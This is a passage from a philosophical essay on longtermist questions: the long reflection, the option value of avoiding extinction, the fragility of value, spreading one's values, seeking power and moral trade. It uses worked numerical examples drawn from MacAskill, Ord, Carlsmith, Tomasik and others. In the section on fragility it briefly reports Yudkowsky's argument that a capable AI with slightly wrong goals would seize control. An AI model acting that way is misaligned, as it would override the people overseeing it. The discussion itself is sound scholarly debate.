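A successful wait would also change the people who lived through it. Hanson expects that they would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might continue forever. Stocker raises a similar worry at the end of his essay, asking why humanity would ever want to stop a collective philosophy project if it could keep one up for 10,000 years.

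A commenter on Schubert's post answered that an endless reflection would still be better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity. Hanson wasn't persuaded and would prefer even an unconstrained version of the future in his book *The Age of Em*, in which copies of human minds run on computers, to an eternal long reflection. The decider's answer depends on what she values. If she wants happy people in the galaxies, she would get none under an endless ban. She could make the ban expire unless each generation renewed it, but then it might expire before anyone had thought enough.

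Social pressure could also determine what people conclude. Stocker suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, and that philosophers in the long reflection might defend whatever theirs depends on. If a society became safe by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers might be unwilling to conclude that those minds had mattered. One reader of Hanson's essay feared that the winning values would just be those that spread best from person to person. Cotton-Barratt worries that some ingredients could distort a good reflective process from the inside, and Aldred's reading list gives malevolence and ideological fanaticism as possible examples.

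All these pressures could produce agreement that would be hard to distinguish from agreement produced by good arguments. MacAskill's refusal to commit to a single method offers some protection, but only if people can disagree without being penalised. Ten billion people in one continuous conversation might end up with less varied views than ten communities that rarely spoke to each other. If those communities independently reached the same conclusion, that would be much better evidence that the arguments were good.

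### Years instead of millennia

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, defends a much quicker version of Ord's proposal. It agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected, and says that Ord never meant his proposal to be so exact. Once AI can do intellectual work, it might make more progress on these questions in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Soares also prefers a short reflection if that is enough.

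Stocker had already considered this reply and given some figures for it. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many (10⁴²) every second. Nobody knows how much of moral philosophy consists of computation. Stocker suspects that good philosophy also needs the pressures of a particular time and place, as when Thucydides drew lasting lessons from a war he had lived through.

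The 2026 essay argues from history that even a short pause matters. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today we might take factory farming. Earlier societies also believed they had avoided serious moral error, so our own confidence is weak evidence that we have. The argument doesn't require moral realism, since someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still make the universe more beautiful by planning carefully.

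Some people doubt that more reflection would help. The author replies that we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already, so anyone who opposes more reflection should probably want less. This reply doesn't address the main complaint, which is that the power needed to enforce the wait is too dangerous. Stocker and Hanson could believe that and still accept that more thought would improve the decision.

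A short wait deals with that complaint better than a long one. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years, and people who want a galaxy can expect to live long enough to get one. But somebody first has to build the machines that do the thinking, and Stocker points out that people could take the wrong path while they build them. Whoever chose the machines' instructions might also decide the outcome without anyone noticing.

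A reader of the 2026 essay raises another problem. People who reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to go wrong, because each step may contain an error. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of fifty has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no error. The reader would therefore have people reflect while they expand into space. That is good advice when people can undo an experiment, but they can't undo permanent claims on galaxies, so it would be safer to try out new ways of living close to home.

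### The option value argument

Bostrom argued in 2013 that uncertainty about values is also a reason to prevent extinction. Siebe Rozendal reconstructs the argument in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019) before criticising it. The argument starts from the premise that we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims. Given this uncertainty, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. Preventing extinction preserves this ability, so it has great option value.

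Part of the argument's appeal is that extinction can't be undone. If humanity survives and later concludes that its future will be bad, it can still shrink or even let itself die out, as MacAskill pointed out in 2014.

Bostrom wanted a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely, but Rozendal objects that survival doesn't guarantee wisdom. An option is worth a lot when the future is uncertain and the option can't be recovered once lost, but only if someone can use it well. Later people would need both the ability to change course and the motivation to do so when the future looked bad. If they had both, they would probably have avoided a bad future in the first place.

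Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the same objection about the option of not settling space. To use that option well, later people would need good values and a good understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate so well that no group set off alone. Being a little better than us in each respect wouldn't be enough.

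Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They assume that ideal reflection is equally likely to lead us to care mainly about preventing bad things such as suffering or to hold a balanced view that also values creating good things. They also assume that the future is equally likely to belong to good people who share our reflective values or to people who are indifferent to them. The table gives the value of settling space in each case, before anyone uses the option not to settle it.

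| What we would value after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The option changes only the case in which good people care mainly about preventing bad things. They stay at home, so the value of that case rises from −10 to 0. If all four cases are equally likely, the option is worth 10/4, or 2.5. It would be worth another 25 if indifferent people were also willing to stay at home in the case worth −100. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model in which the 90 per cent confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9 and the option was worth 0.07.

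### Why the option fails in bad futures

Suppose the decider thinks that there is a probability of 0.2 that humanity's future will be badly run and worth −50. The rulers of this future would end or reform it with probability *q*, which would bring its value to 0. The possibility that they will do so is worth

0.2 × q × 50 = 10q

If *q* is 0.5, the option is worth 5 units, which is half the expected harm. If *q* is 0.02, it is worth 0.2.

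She could easily get *q* wrong by thinking about later generations in general. Suppose that well-run futures, which have a probability of 0.8, contain people who would correct such a disaster with probability 0.9, while the rulers of the badly run future would do so with probability 0.02. The average over all futures is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.724

If she used this average, she would value the option at 7.24, about 36 times its correct value. Nearly all the people who would correct the disaster live in futures where it hasn't happened.

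Later generations are more likely to decide well if things have already gone well. A future might be terrible because its rulers don't care about suffering, because they silence those who do, or because rival groups can't agree to stop. Any of these would also make the rulers less likely to use the option left to them. In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Winston Oswald-Drummond (2023) asks why such worlds would be so bad if their inhabitants could reflect carefully and coordinate to end them.

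The calculation includes only one chance of reform, but there may be many under a bad government that isn't locked in. If each new ruler independently had a 2 per cent chance of reforming it, the chance that at least one of fifty rulers did so would be about 64 per cent. Reform wouldn't undo the suffering of earlier centuries, but it could save most of a very long future. The objection is therefore strongest against futures in which bad rulers have made their power permanent.

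The option can also disappear when nobody is malicious. Oswald-Drummond quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about risks of extreme suffering, as warning that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. In that case, the decider's ban on permanent claims would help preserve the ability to coordinate, which survival alone wouldn't.

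A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's essay says that the argument for keeping options open works best when the options are one's own, and that humanity is a very different agent from oneself. Even after careful thought, humanity might accept a serious risk of extreme suffering in return for great benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. If the decider's reflective values oppose this, waiting gives other people more time to prepare to do something she would hate.

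An open future leaves room for deterioration as well as reform. Rozendal points out that a small group might be able to drive humanity extinct when the future looks overwhelmingly positive. Suppose the well-run futures in the example are worth 40, and keeping the option of extinction open adds a 1 per cent chance that somebody uses it to destroy one of them. The expected loss is

0.8 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.32

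This is more than the 0.2 gained when *q* is 0.02. With these numbers, the decider would be better off if nobody had the option.

### Correcting mistakes in a healthy society

None of these critics thinks that option value is always negligible. Oswald-Drummond criticises one reason for preventing extinction, but explicitly does not recommend making extinction more likely. He wants people to put some effort into preventing the worst futures in advance. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, similarly rejects Bostrom's Maxipok rule on the grounds that people can influence the long-term future in many ways besides reducing existential risk.

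Lukas Gloor makes the objection on behalf of people who think preventing bad outcomes matters most, but he accepts several reasons to value later people's ability to choose. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and wise people could reduce it. They might also discover facts that change which outcomes look dangerous. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the option is worth more to someone who is unsure what is right than to someone who is unsure whether future people will be altruistic. For example, someone who doesn't know whether digital minds can suffer, but trusts later generations, has a good reason to wait for their answer.

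Suppose, then, that in the well-run futures, which have a probability of 0.8, there is a 30 per cent chance that people begin with a serious mistake. They fill their first colonies with digital minds without recognising that these minds suffer, and this would eventually cost 30 units. If they would discover and correct the mistake in time with probability 0.9, their ability to change course is worth

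0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 30 = 6.48

These people are decent, they argue with one another, and they can act on what they learn. But if the colonies' owners already have claims that they can defend forever, everyone else may discover the suffering and still be unable to stop it.

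## The case that small differences in values cost almost everything

If claims to galaxies become permanent, it matters how closely the owners' values match the decider's. Christiano thought that a rough match would preserve about a tenth of the value. On a much bleaker view, slightly different values are hardly better than completely different ones, so the decider can trust only people who share her values exactly.

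### Fragile value

The main premise comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in *Value is Fragile* that the future would contain almost nothing worthwhile unless something that had inherited human values in detail shaped it. Human value has many parts, and he thought that losing any one of several could destroy nearly all of the future's worth: "A single blow and all value shatters." People who never got bored might replay one perfect experience for eternity. People who didn't care about contact with reality might live in pleasant illusions generated by machines. If consciousness were lost, machines could thrive across the galaxies with nobody there to enjoy it.

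It is less clear how much has to go wrong before almost everything is lost. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important things to keep, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. That leaves room for a lot of disagreement. But elsewhere he imagines an exact description of worthwhile happiness, 1,000 bytes long, and claims that the value falls off rapidly as one starts to change it. This stricter claim is the one that should worry the decider, because few of the eight billion voters lack sympathy or boredom, but they may all have slightly different ideas of happiness from hers.

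Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. She says one could also call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks human. Yet software that learns to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. Leaving out a part may be disastrous but still unlikely to happen.

Some of the differences that Yudkowsky thinks would make a future nearly worthless are quite common between people, though. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If they still felt that way after reflection, their ideal future would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith doesn't like experience machines either, but he strongly prefers a universe full of bliss to one full of paperclips, the field's usual example of a worthless goal.

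### How similar goals come apart

The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Two goals may favour similar choices when the options are limited. A powerful enough agent searches a far larger range of options, including very strange ones, and across that range the two goals may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the best option for one goal is no better for the other than an option picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anybody.

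Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that the lines split, and you may end up in Richmond or in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Two hypothetical hedonists, Ana and Ben, agree that only happiness matters, but Ana thinks the best experience is serenity and Ben thinks it is elation. The table gives invented values for four things they might do with the same resources.

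| Option | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a painful disease | 10 | 10 |
| Build minds that feel only serenity | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Build minds that feel only elation | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Build minds that feel both | 900,000 | 900,000 |

As long as curing the disease is the best thing anyone can do, Ana would gladly let Ben decide. But once Ben can design minds, he chooses pure elation. Compared with the mixed minds, this gains him 100,000 units by his measure and loses Ana 899,990 by hers. The value share of letting Ben choose is 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. Carlsmith, who credits the example to Carl Shulman, calls the rival products hedonium-1 and hedonium-2.

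Ben might do this damage without disliking anything that Ana values. Suppose elated minds need fewer resources without memories. If Ben doesn't care about memory, he will leave it out to make room for more minds, even if Ana thinks happiness without memory is pointless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective ignores to an extreme. Carlsmith thinks this falls well short of proving that value is fragile. It shows how the loss could happen, but keeping an ignored feature may take no extra resources.

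The size of the loss depends on the numbers in the table, and nobody knows what they would be. Elation is still a kind of happiness, so Ana might value Ben's favourite minds at 500,000 instead of 10, which would give his choice a value share of 0.5. Carlsmith objects more generally that believers in fragility need to explain when and why the two goals diverge.

### From other people to oneself

Yudkowsky argued that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would take control and rearrange the universe to suit those goals. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to people.

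Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they learn from one another, so their values are probably much closer to each other's than to a machine's. But if the extremal Goodhart argument is right, even a very small difference in values could be disastrous, and nobody has shown that the differences between humans are small enough to be safe. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care mainly about suffering. The two groups may think in the same style and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering.

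Reflection might not make people's values converge, at least if there are no moral truths to find. Yudkowsky points out that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but ultimate goals don't get corrected in the same way. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of interconnected parts, and he thinks their final goals will depend on exactly how these minds resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like people. People's values might converge anyway, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

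Selfishness makes things worse. Even if Bob and Sally have identical personalities, they can want incompatible futures because each wants good things for themselves.

The same reasoning applies to the decider's own later self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might shift her values a little for no good reason. If any small shift means losing almost everything, she can't trust herself to decide next week. She has to take control as the person she is at this exact moment, but by the time she has worked this out, she is already a later self.

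Carlsmith calls this attitude a deeper atheism, because whoever holds it gives up even the trust in other human hearts that Yudkowsky keeps. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky endorses it. Carlsmith describes it as a warning, and thinks that a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had such power. But he argues that several common premises push towards it: capable agents seek power, somebody will optimise the future intensely, small differences in values are fatal, and only a person's starting point constrains where their reflection leads. To avoid the bleak conclusion, anyone who accepts all four must revise one or add some further fact, such as convergence. Carlsmith doesn't think this is necessarily difficult, since he finds the premises questionable in many ways.

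The last step also undermines the decider's own standard. Her reflective values are those she would hold after a century of study, so if every small change in values meant losing almost everything of value, the study that was supposed to improve her plan would ruin it. She could answer that she welcomes changes that come from learning and argument, and objects only to those with irrelevant causes. That answer is sensible, but it commits her to trusting values that differ from her present ones if they developed in the right way, and some other people's values may have developed in the same way.

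### Spreading one's own values

Someone who fears small differences in values but can't impose her own on the world might try to make other people's values more like hers. Brian Tomasik argues for this in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because he fears that settling space would cause astronomical suffering. In the essay, he argues on behalf of Bob, a hypothetical utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible.

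Tomasik gives a universe full of utilitronium a value of 1, and an empty universe a value of 0. He assumes at first that any other future is also worth roughly 0 to Bob. Let P be the probability that humans settle space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number of them who want utilitronium. The future's expected value to Bob is then

P × U/N

Suppose P is 0.4 and one competitor in a hundred agrees with Bob, which makes the future worth 0.004. Increasing P by 0.1 per cent of its present value adds 0.000004, while increasing the number of supporters by 5 per cent adds 0.0002, fifty times as much. Tomasik thinks an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to achieve that 0.1 per cent increase in P, whereas a similar organisation promoting utilitronium might increase its supporters by 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The advantage shrinks as an idea becomes popular,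 because 50,000 converts would add only 0.1 per cent to 50 million existing supporters.

He then drops the assumption that other futures are worthless and gives them a value of E. If X is the percentage increase in P and Y is the percentage increase in supporters, preventing extinction is better than spreading values by a factor of about

(X/Y) × (1 + E ÷ (U/N))

With 5,000 supporters among 500 million competitors and an E of 0.0001, the expression in brackets is 11. Tomasik still favours spreading values, because with so few supporters he thinks X could easily be a thousandth of Y. But if E is 0.1, as Christiano's factor of 10 suggests, the expression is about 10,000, and preventing extinction is ten times better at that same ratio of X to Y. If E is 0.1 but one person in a hundred is a supporter, the expression is only about 11, and spreading values is still better if X is a fiftieth of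 Y. So for people with very rare values, Tomasik's argument works only if other futures are almost worthless. For people with moderately rare values, it can work without that assumption, provided that winning converts is as easy as he thinks.

Tomasik also admits that U/N should be the proportion of supporters in the far future, and that an increase today might disappear as converts drift away. He replies that people may find a way to lock in values within the next few centuries, which would preserve whatever gains remained by then.

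The argument applies to nearly anyone with an unusual goal. Tomasik's examples include an egoist who wants countless happy copies of himself, a Christian who simulates vast numbers of tiny minds that accept Jesus as their saviour, and someone who wants the future to contain more cheesecake. If they all campaign against one another, most of their efforts will cancel out.

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) replied that changing society's long-term values is unlikely to be a reasonable goal. He thought it far-fetched that anyone could do it, but his main objection was that success wouldn't be particularly desirable. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasons for preferring to enlarge the total that everyone shares. People with different values would all be better off if everyone did this instead of fighting for a larger share.

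Suppose two equal groups can either help humanity reach more galaxies or try to convert each other. If both help, each gets 60 galaxies. If both try to convert, each gets 45. If only one tries to convert, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each group does better by converting, whatever the other does, so both may end up with 45 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Christiano says he would often cooperate in one even with no realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate. He asks us to imagine playing against a perfect copy of ourselves made seconds ago, and thinks such cases are a problem for simple theories of rational choice. He also gives a practical reason to cooperate, since much of what altruists can achieve depends on other people supporting their projects.

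Tomasik had argued that his choices were too weakly linked to other people's for this kind of reasoning to matter much. He later added a note to his essay saying that he now disagrees with it to the extent that it encourages people to defect in such dilemmas. The note also says that Christiano's case for compromise is more persuasive than he had realised. He still defends using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about. That seems right, since people on any side can benefit from a good argument and remain free to reject it.

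Christiano's policy can leave cooperative people open to exploitation. A reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* complains that the biggest winners often preach about growing the pie while quietly arranging to take it. The reader proposes setting rules beforehand, much as free software licences stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who wrote the code. Anyone who plans to cooperate should therefore ask whether anything will make the others cooperate too.

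### The argument for seeking power

In their Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that the main practical lesson of fragility is to get as much power as you can. Seeking power does seem a more direct response than winning converts if small differences in values mean losing almost everything and nobody else will come to want what you want.

They begin with their pessimistic scenario, a world in which hardly anyone converges and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. Suppose you have a billionth of that power, and by devoting your life to gaining influence you increase it a hundredfold. This raises the future's value to a millionth. The gain is

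10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶

You could make the future a hundred times better by your own standards and still gain only about a millionth of what total control would have brought.

Now suppose that a fairly large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would reach the same values under good conditions and act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival in this world and assume that, if it survives, it will achieve 10 per cent of the best attainable value. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand then gains

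0.00001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

This equals the gain from a lifetime of seeking power in the first world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devoted their life to improving humanity's prospects could do more than this, so they would mostly act as if broad convergence were possible.

The comparison also depends on how likely each world is. If the world without convergence has a probability of 0.9, seeking power is worth 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ in expectation. To match that, ordinary efforts that help only in the convergent world would have to gain nine parts in a million there, which is harder but may still be achievable.

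The figures also give equal weight to the best future in each world. MacAskill would give more weight to the best future in the world with convergence. He expects that without convergence his reflective preferences would be closer to common sense, and that with convergence he would be more likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. He and Moorhouse call this a much more debatable reason. It does not apply to a decider who already cares equally about the galaxies in both worlds.

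Their reply works best for people who start with almost no power. They make an exception for anyone who can multiply their power enormously, but someone who already has a great deal can gain a lot without multiplying it by much. For example, a ruler who controls 1 per cent of all power might be able to gain another 1 per cent. If nobody converges and the future's value to her is proportional to her share of power, she gains 0.01, ten thousand times what the ordinary person gained. To gain as much in the convergent world, she would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points.

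The decider already has complete control for a year. If nobody's values would converge after reflection, she could lose nearly everything by giving it up. If most people would reach the same values, she probably would too, so she still wouldn't clearly need to give it up. The figures that should discourage nearly everyone else from seeking power therefore give her no reason to share hers.

She would need another reason, such as doubt about her own reflection or about her right to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that when only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. If one person in ten would reach that view and act on it, a ruler picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being one of them, while a group of fifty has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one. That person would still need to be able to win some concessions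 from the other forty-nine.

### When value levels off

The case for seeking power is strongest for someone whose values are *linear* in resources, so that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. Other people's values may be *bounded*, so that each extra galaxy adds less and the total never passes a ceiling. Suppose a decider with bounded values assigns a value of *g*/(*g* + 1) to *g* galaxies used as she would wish. The table shows the value share for each kind of decider if the remaining galaxies are worthless to her.

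| Galaxies used as she would wish | Linear values | Bounded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If other people fill 990 galaxies with the wrong kind of happiness, the linear decider loses 99 per cent of the value and the bounded decider loses 9 per cent.

The two would also behave differently if they had a chance to seize power. If each had to choose between ten galaxies for certain and a 10 per cent chance of all thousand, with none otherwise, both would value the gamble at 0.1. The linear decider would take it because ten galaxies are worth only 0.01 to her, but they are worth 0.91 to the bounded decider, who would decline.

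Bounded values don't help someone who gets no galaxies at all. They may not help if other people create terrible things either, because the value of good things can have a ceiling while the badness of suffering has none. Suppose the bounded decider has her ten galaxies, and a hundred others contain suffering that she values at −0.02 per galaxy. The total is

0.91 − 100 × 0.02 = −1.09

She would then prefer an empty universe, although she got almost everything she wanted for her own galaxies.

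### A problem about the balance of power

Small differences in values are most dangerous when somebody can pursue one goal unopposed. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe, but pointed out that this requires one agent to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

Carlsmith similarly argues that much of the horror comes from imagining that anyone becomes dictator of the universe and optimises it as hard as possible. People have never shared exactly the same values. They live together partly because they share some norms, and partly because checks and balances stop any of them from imposing a complete plan on the rest. He writes that coexistence involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as all-powerful rulers. He is therefore wary of judging people or AI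 systems by how much one would like the universe they would build if nobody could stop them.

A reader of his essay points out that as the population grows, each new person has slightly different values from yours and reduces your share of the world's power. Yet the reader doubts that you would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, if Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion. Other people also grow food, invent medicines and buy what you make. The example shows that people with different values can benefit one another when none of them has complete control, but it can't show what any of them would do with a galaxy of their own.

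A future with many powerful agents could still be nearly worthless to us, even if they trade and live in peace. Carlsmith imagines one in which some agents want only staples and others want only thumbtacks. If everyone with power is indifferent to your welfare, they will probably treat you badly. So people with good values need enough power to protect what they care about, though Carlsmith insists that this is far less power than a dictator has.

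If the decider accepts this, she should worry less about finding someone whose values exactly match hers and more about who will be able to stop whom. She could avoid giving all thousand galaxies to one person and make sure that people who care about others' welfare hold some of them. But a balance of power works only while people can affect one another. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks, each owner of a permanent claim will have complete control over her territory and can pursue a single goal there as far as she likes.

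## The case for dividing the future among rival values

If each owner has complete control over her own galaxies, the decider's plan depends on who gets which galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever agree on the best use of a galaxy. They are more hopeful that people who disagree can each get most of what they want, because those people may care most about different things. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls this the most likely way to come close to the best future. His estimate of 5 to 10 per cent already allows for it, so he doesn't expect it to happen.

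### How people trade across a moral disagreement

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because the meat industry makes animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, but he doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. Each is frustrated that the other won't make what looks like a small sacrifice. Although neither has persuaded the other, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles the good she does for animals at a modest cost, and Paul sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor by changing what he eats.

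Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It can work even between direct opponents. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their gifts roughly cancel out. If they both think well of Oxfam, each would prefer that it get the whole $2,000.

Both sides must prefer the trade to the *default*, which is what would happen if they made no deal. Ideally, no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Each side also has to trust the other about two things. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't eating bacon at work, which Ord calls factual trust. She also needs to know that he wasn't about to give up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Regular checks and deposits can address the first concern, but no contract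 can establish what Paul would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself.

Ord finds strikingly little moral trade today. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites paired Ralph Nader supporters in swing states with Al Gore supporters in safe states so that they could swap votes. Gore gained a vote where it might change the result, and Nader still got one towards the 5 per cent he needed for federal funding. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to cancel Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the money to charity, but it closed before arranging any trades. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that each side may overrate its own campaign, or that donors may care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy.

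In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to find many more deals and to make contracts that nobody can break. That would solve the problem of factual trust. But a group that always meant to leave its galaxies wild could still pretend it planned to settle them and demand payment for leaving them alone.

### The Milky Way and the other galaxies

The main example in the Forethought essay has two groups. One wants a society that is good by ordinary standards, and the Milky Way is big enough for it. The other group, total utilitarians, wants as much welfare as possible wherever it can exist. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

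This example uses invented numbers and adds the Milky Way to the decider's thousand galaxies. The common-sense group thinks the Milky Way holds 99 per cent of the possible value, with the other 1 per cent spread evenly over the remaining thousand galaxies. The utilitarians value all 1,001 galaxies equally. Each group thinks a galaxy is worthless if the other group uses it. The table shows what share of the possible value each arrangement achieves by each group's own values.

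| Arrangement | Common-sense group | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, with a common-sense majority | 1 | 0 |
| Majority rule, with a utilitarian majority | 0 | 1 |
| Equal split of every galaxy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trade | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Someone who couldn't tell which group she would join after reflection would expect 0.5 from either an equal split or a vote that could go either way. She would get at least 0.99 from the trade.

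Even a tiny minority can do well. Suppose the utilitarians start with only 1 per cent of every galaxy, which gives them a value share of 0.01 and the common-sense group 0.99. They offer their slice of the Milky Way in return for half of the other group's claims elsewhere, which come to 495 galaxies. The common-sense group gains 0.0099 in the Milky Way and gives up

495 × 0.00001 = 0.00495

so it is better off. The utilitarians now hold 505 galaxies, and their value share has risen from 0.01 to about 0.5.

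### Other differences that help

Trade works unusually well in this example because the two groups hardly compete for anything. But groups can also differ in the resources they need, not just the places they want. Tomasik points out that a group making steel would need planets rich in iron, while one running simulated minds would need stars for energy. Some people may also want benefits soon, for those alive today, and might give up a large claim on the distant future to get them.

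Groups can also trade because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose a cautious group holds claims to ten distant galaxies, each with an even chance of already being occupied by aliens. It might gladly swap all ten for four nearby galaxies known to be unoccupied. A group that cares only about the expected number of galaxies would also gain, because it would give up four for an average of five unoccupied ones.

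Two groups can sometimes use the same matter to satisfy both their values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who want bliss and people who want wisdom agreeing to create minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose Ana and Ben, the hedonists who disagree about whether serenity or elation is best, have a galaxy each. Each assigns a value of 1 to a galaxy of minds that feel their preferred emotion and almost nothing to a galaxy of minds that feel the other. If a galaxy of minds that feel both is worth 0.9 to each of them, they can fill both galaxies with such minds and get 1.8 each instead of about 1.

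The mixed minds must be worth more than 0.5 to each party, or they would do better with their own designs. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that two equal parties can at most double what they had, however good the mixture is. To gain a hundredfold in this way, people would need to find one design that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

### When there is little to gain

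If Ana's and Ben's values are linear in resources, each will value another galaxy just as much however many they already have. They might then be able to trade only if some mixture of their values is good enough for both, and there may be no such mixture. If serenity and elation spoil each other, a galaxy of minds that combine them could be worth only 0.4 to each, and Ana and Ben would have nothing to trade.

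People with similar values can have less to gain from trade than people with very different ones, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "narcissism of small differences". In their Forethought essay, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in a single act, so Annie and Bob compete for every temple, but Claudia can have her forests around either one's temples.

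Some groups would prefer a gamble to a fair division. Tomasik imagines a group that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this group only a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting everything is worth half. Two such groups would both rather toss a coin for everything, though Tomasik thinks such groups are rare. Ord also recommends a coin toss when two groups can complete only one large project together and each would slightly rather work alone than help with the other's project.

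If groups with linear values can't gain much from one another, the number of galaxies each starts with matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of those competing for distant galaxies would be. But great wealth and long reflection might give many more people linear values, including selfish ones, which would shrink the altruists' advantage.

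### Things that everyone values a little

A large number of people can gain far more by cooperating than two can, even if all their values are linear. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulated copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. She values a galaxy of her own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of civilisations at 1, whoever builds it. Each person therefore gets 1,000 if everyone builds copies, but 1,000,000 if everyone builds civilisations.

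The difficulty is that anyone who went on building copies while all the others built civilisations would get

999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999

so everyone has a reason to cheat. Forethought hoped at first that voluntary contracts would solve this, but found it surprisingly hard to stop people from enjoying what others pay for. It now puts more trust in a government that can tax its citizens to pay for what they vote for, and warns against splitting space into millions of independent territories. This is awkward for the decider. Permanent, separate claims protect minorities, but they may also make it impossible to tax anybody.

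The gain also depends on having enough owners. If only 500 people held the galaxies, they would get 500 each by cooperating and 1,000 each by building copies. That is a reason to spread power widely, although Forethought admits that the argument doesn't hold for every plausible kind of preference. Today people tend to give away a fixed fraction of their income regardless of how much good it would do, and cooperation wouldn't change how such people spent their money. The goal people share may also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, and then it would be better if they had all built copies instead.

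### Strength and timing

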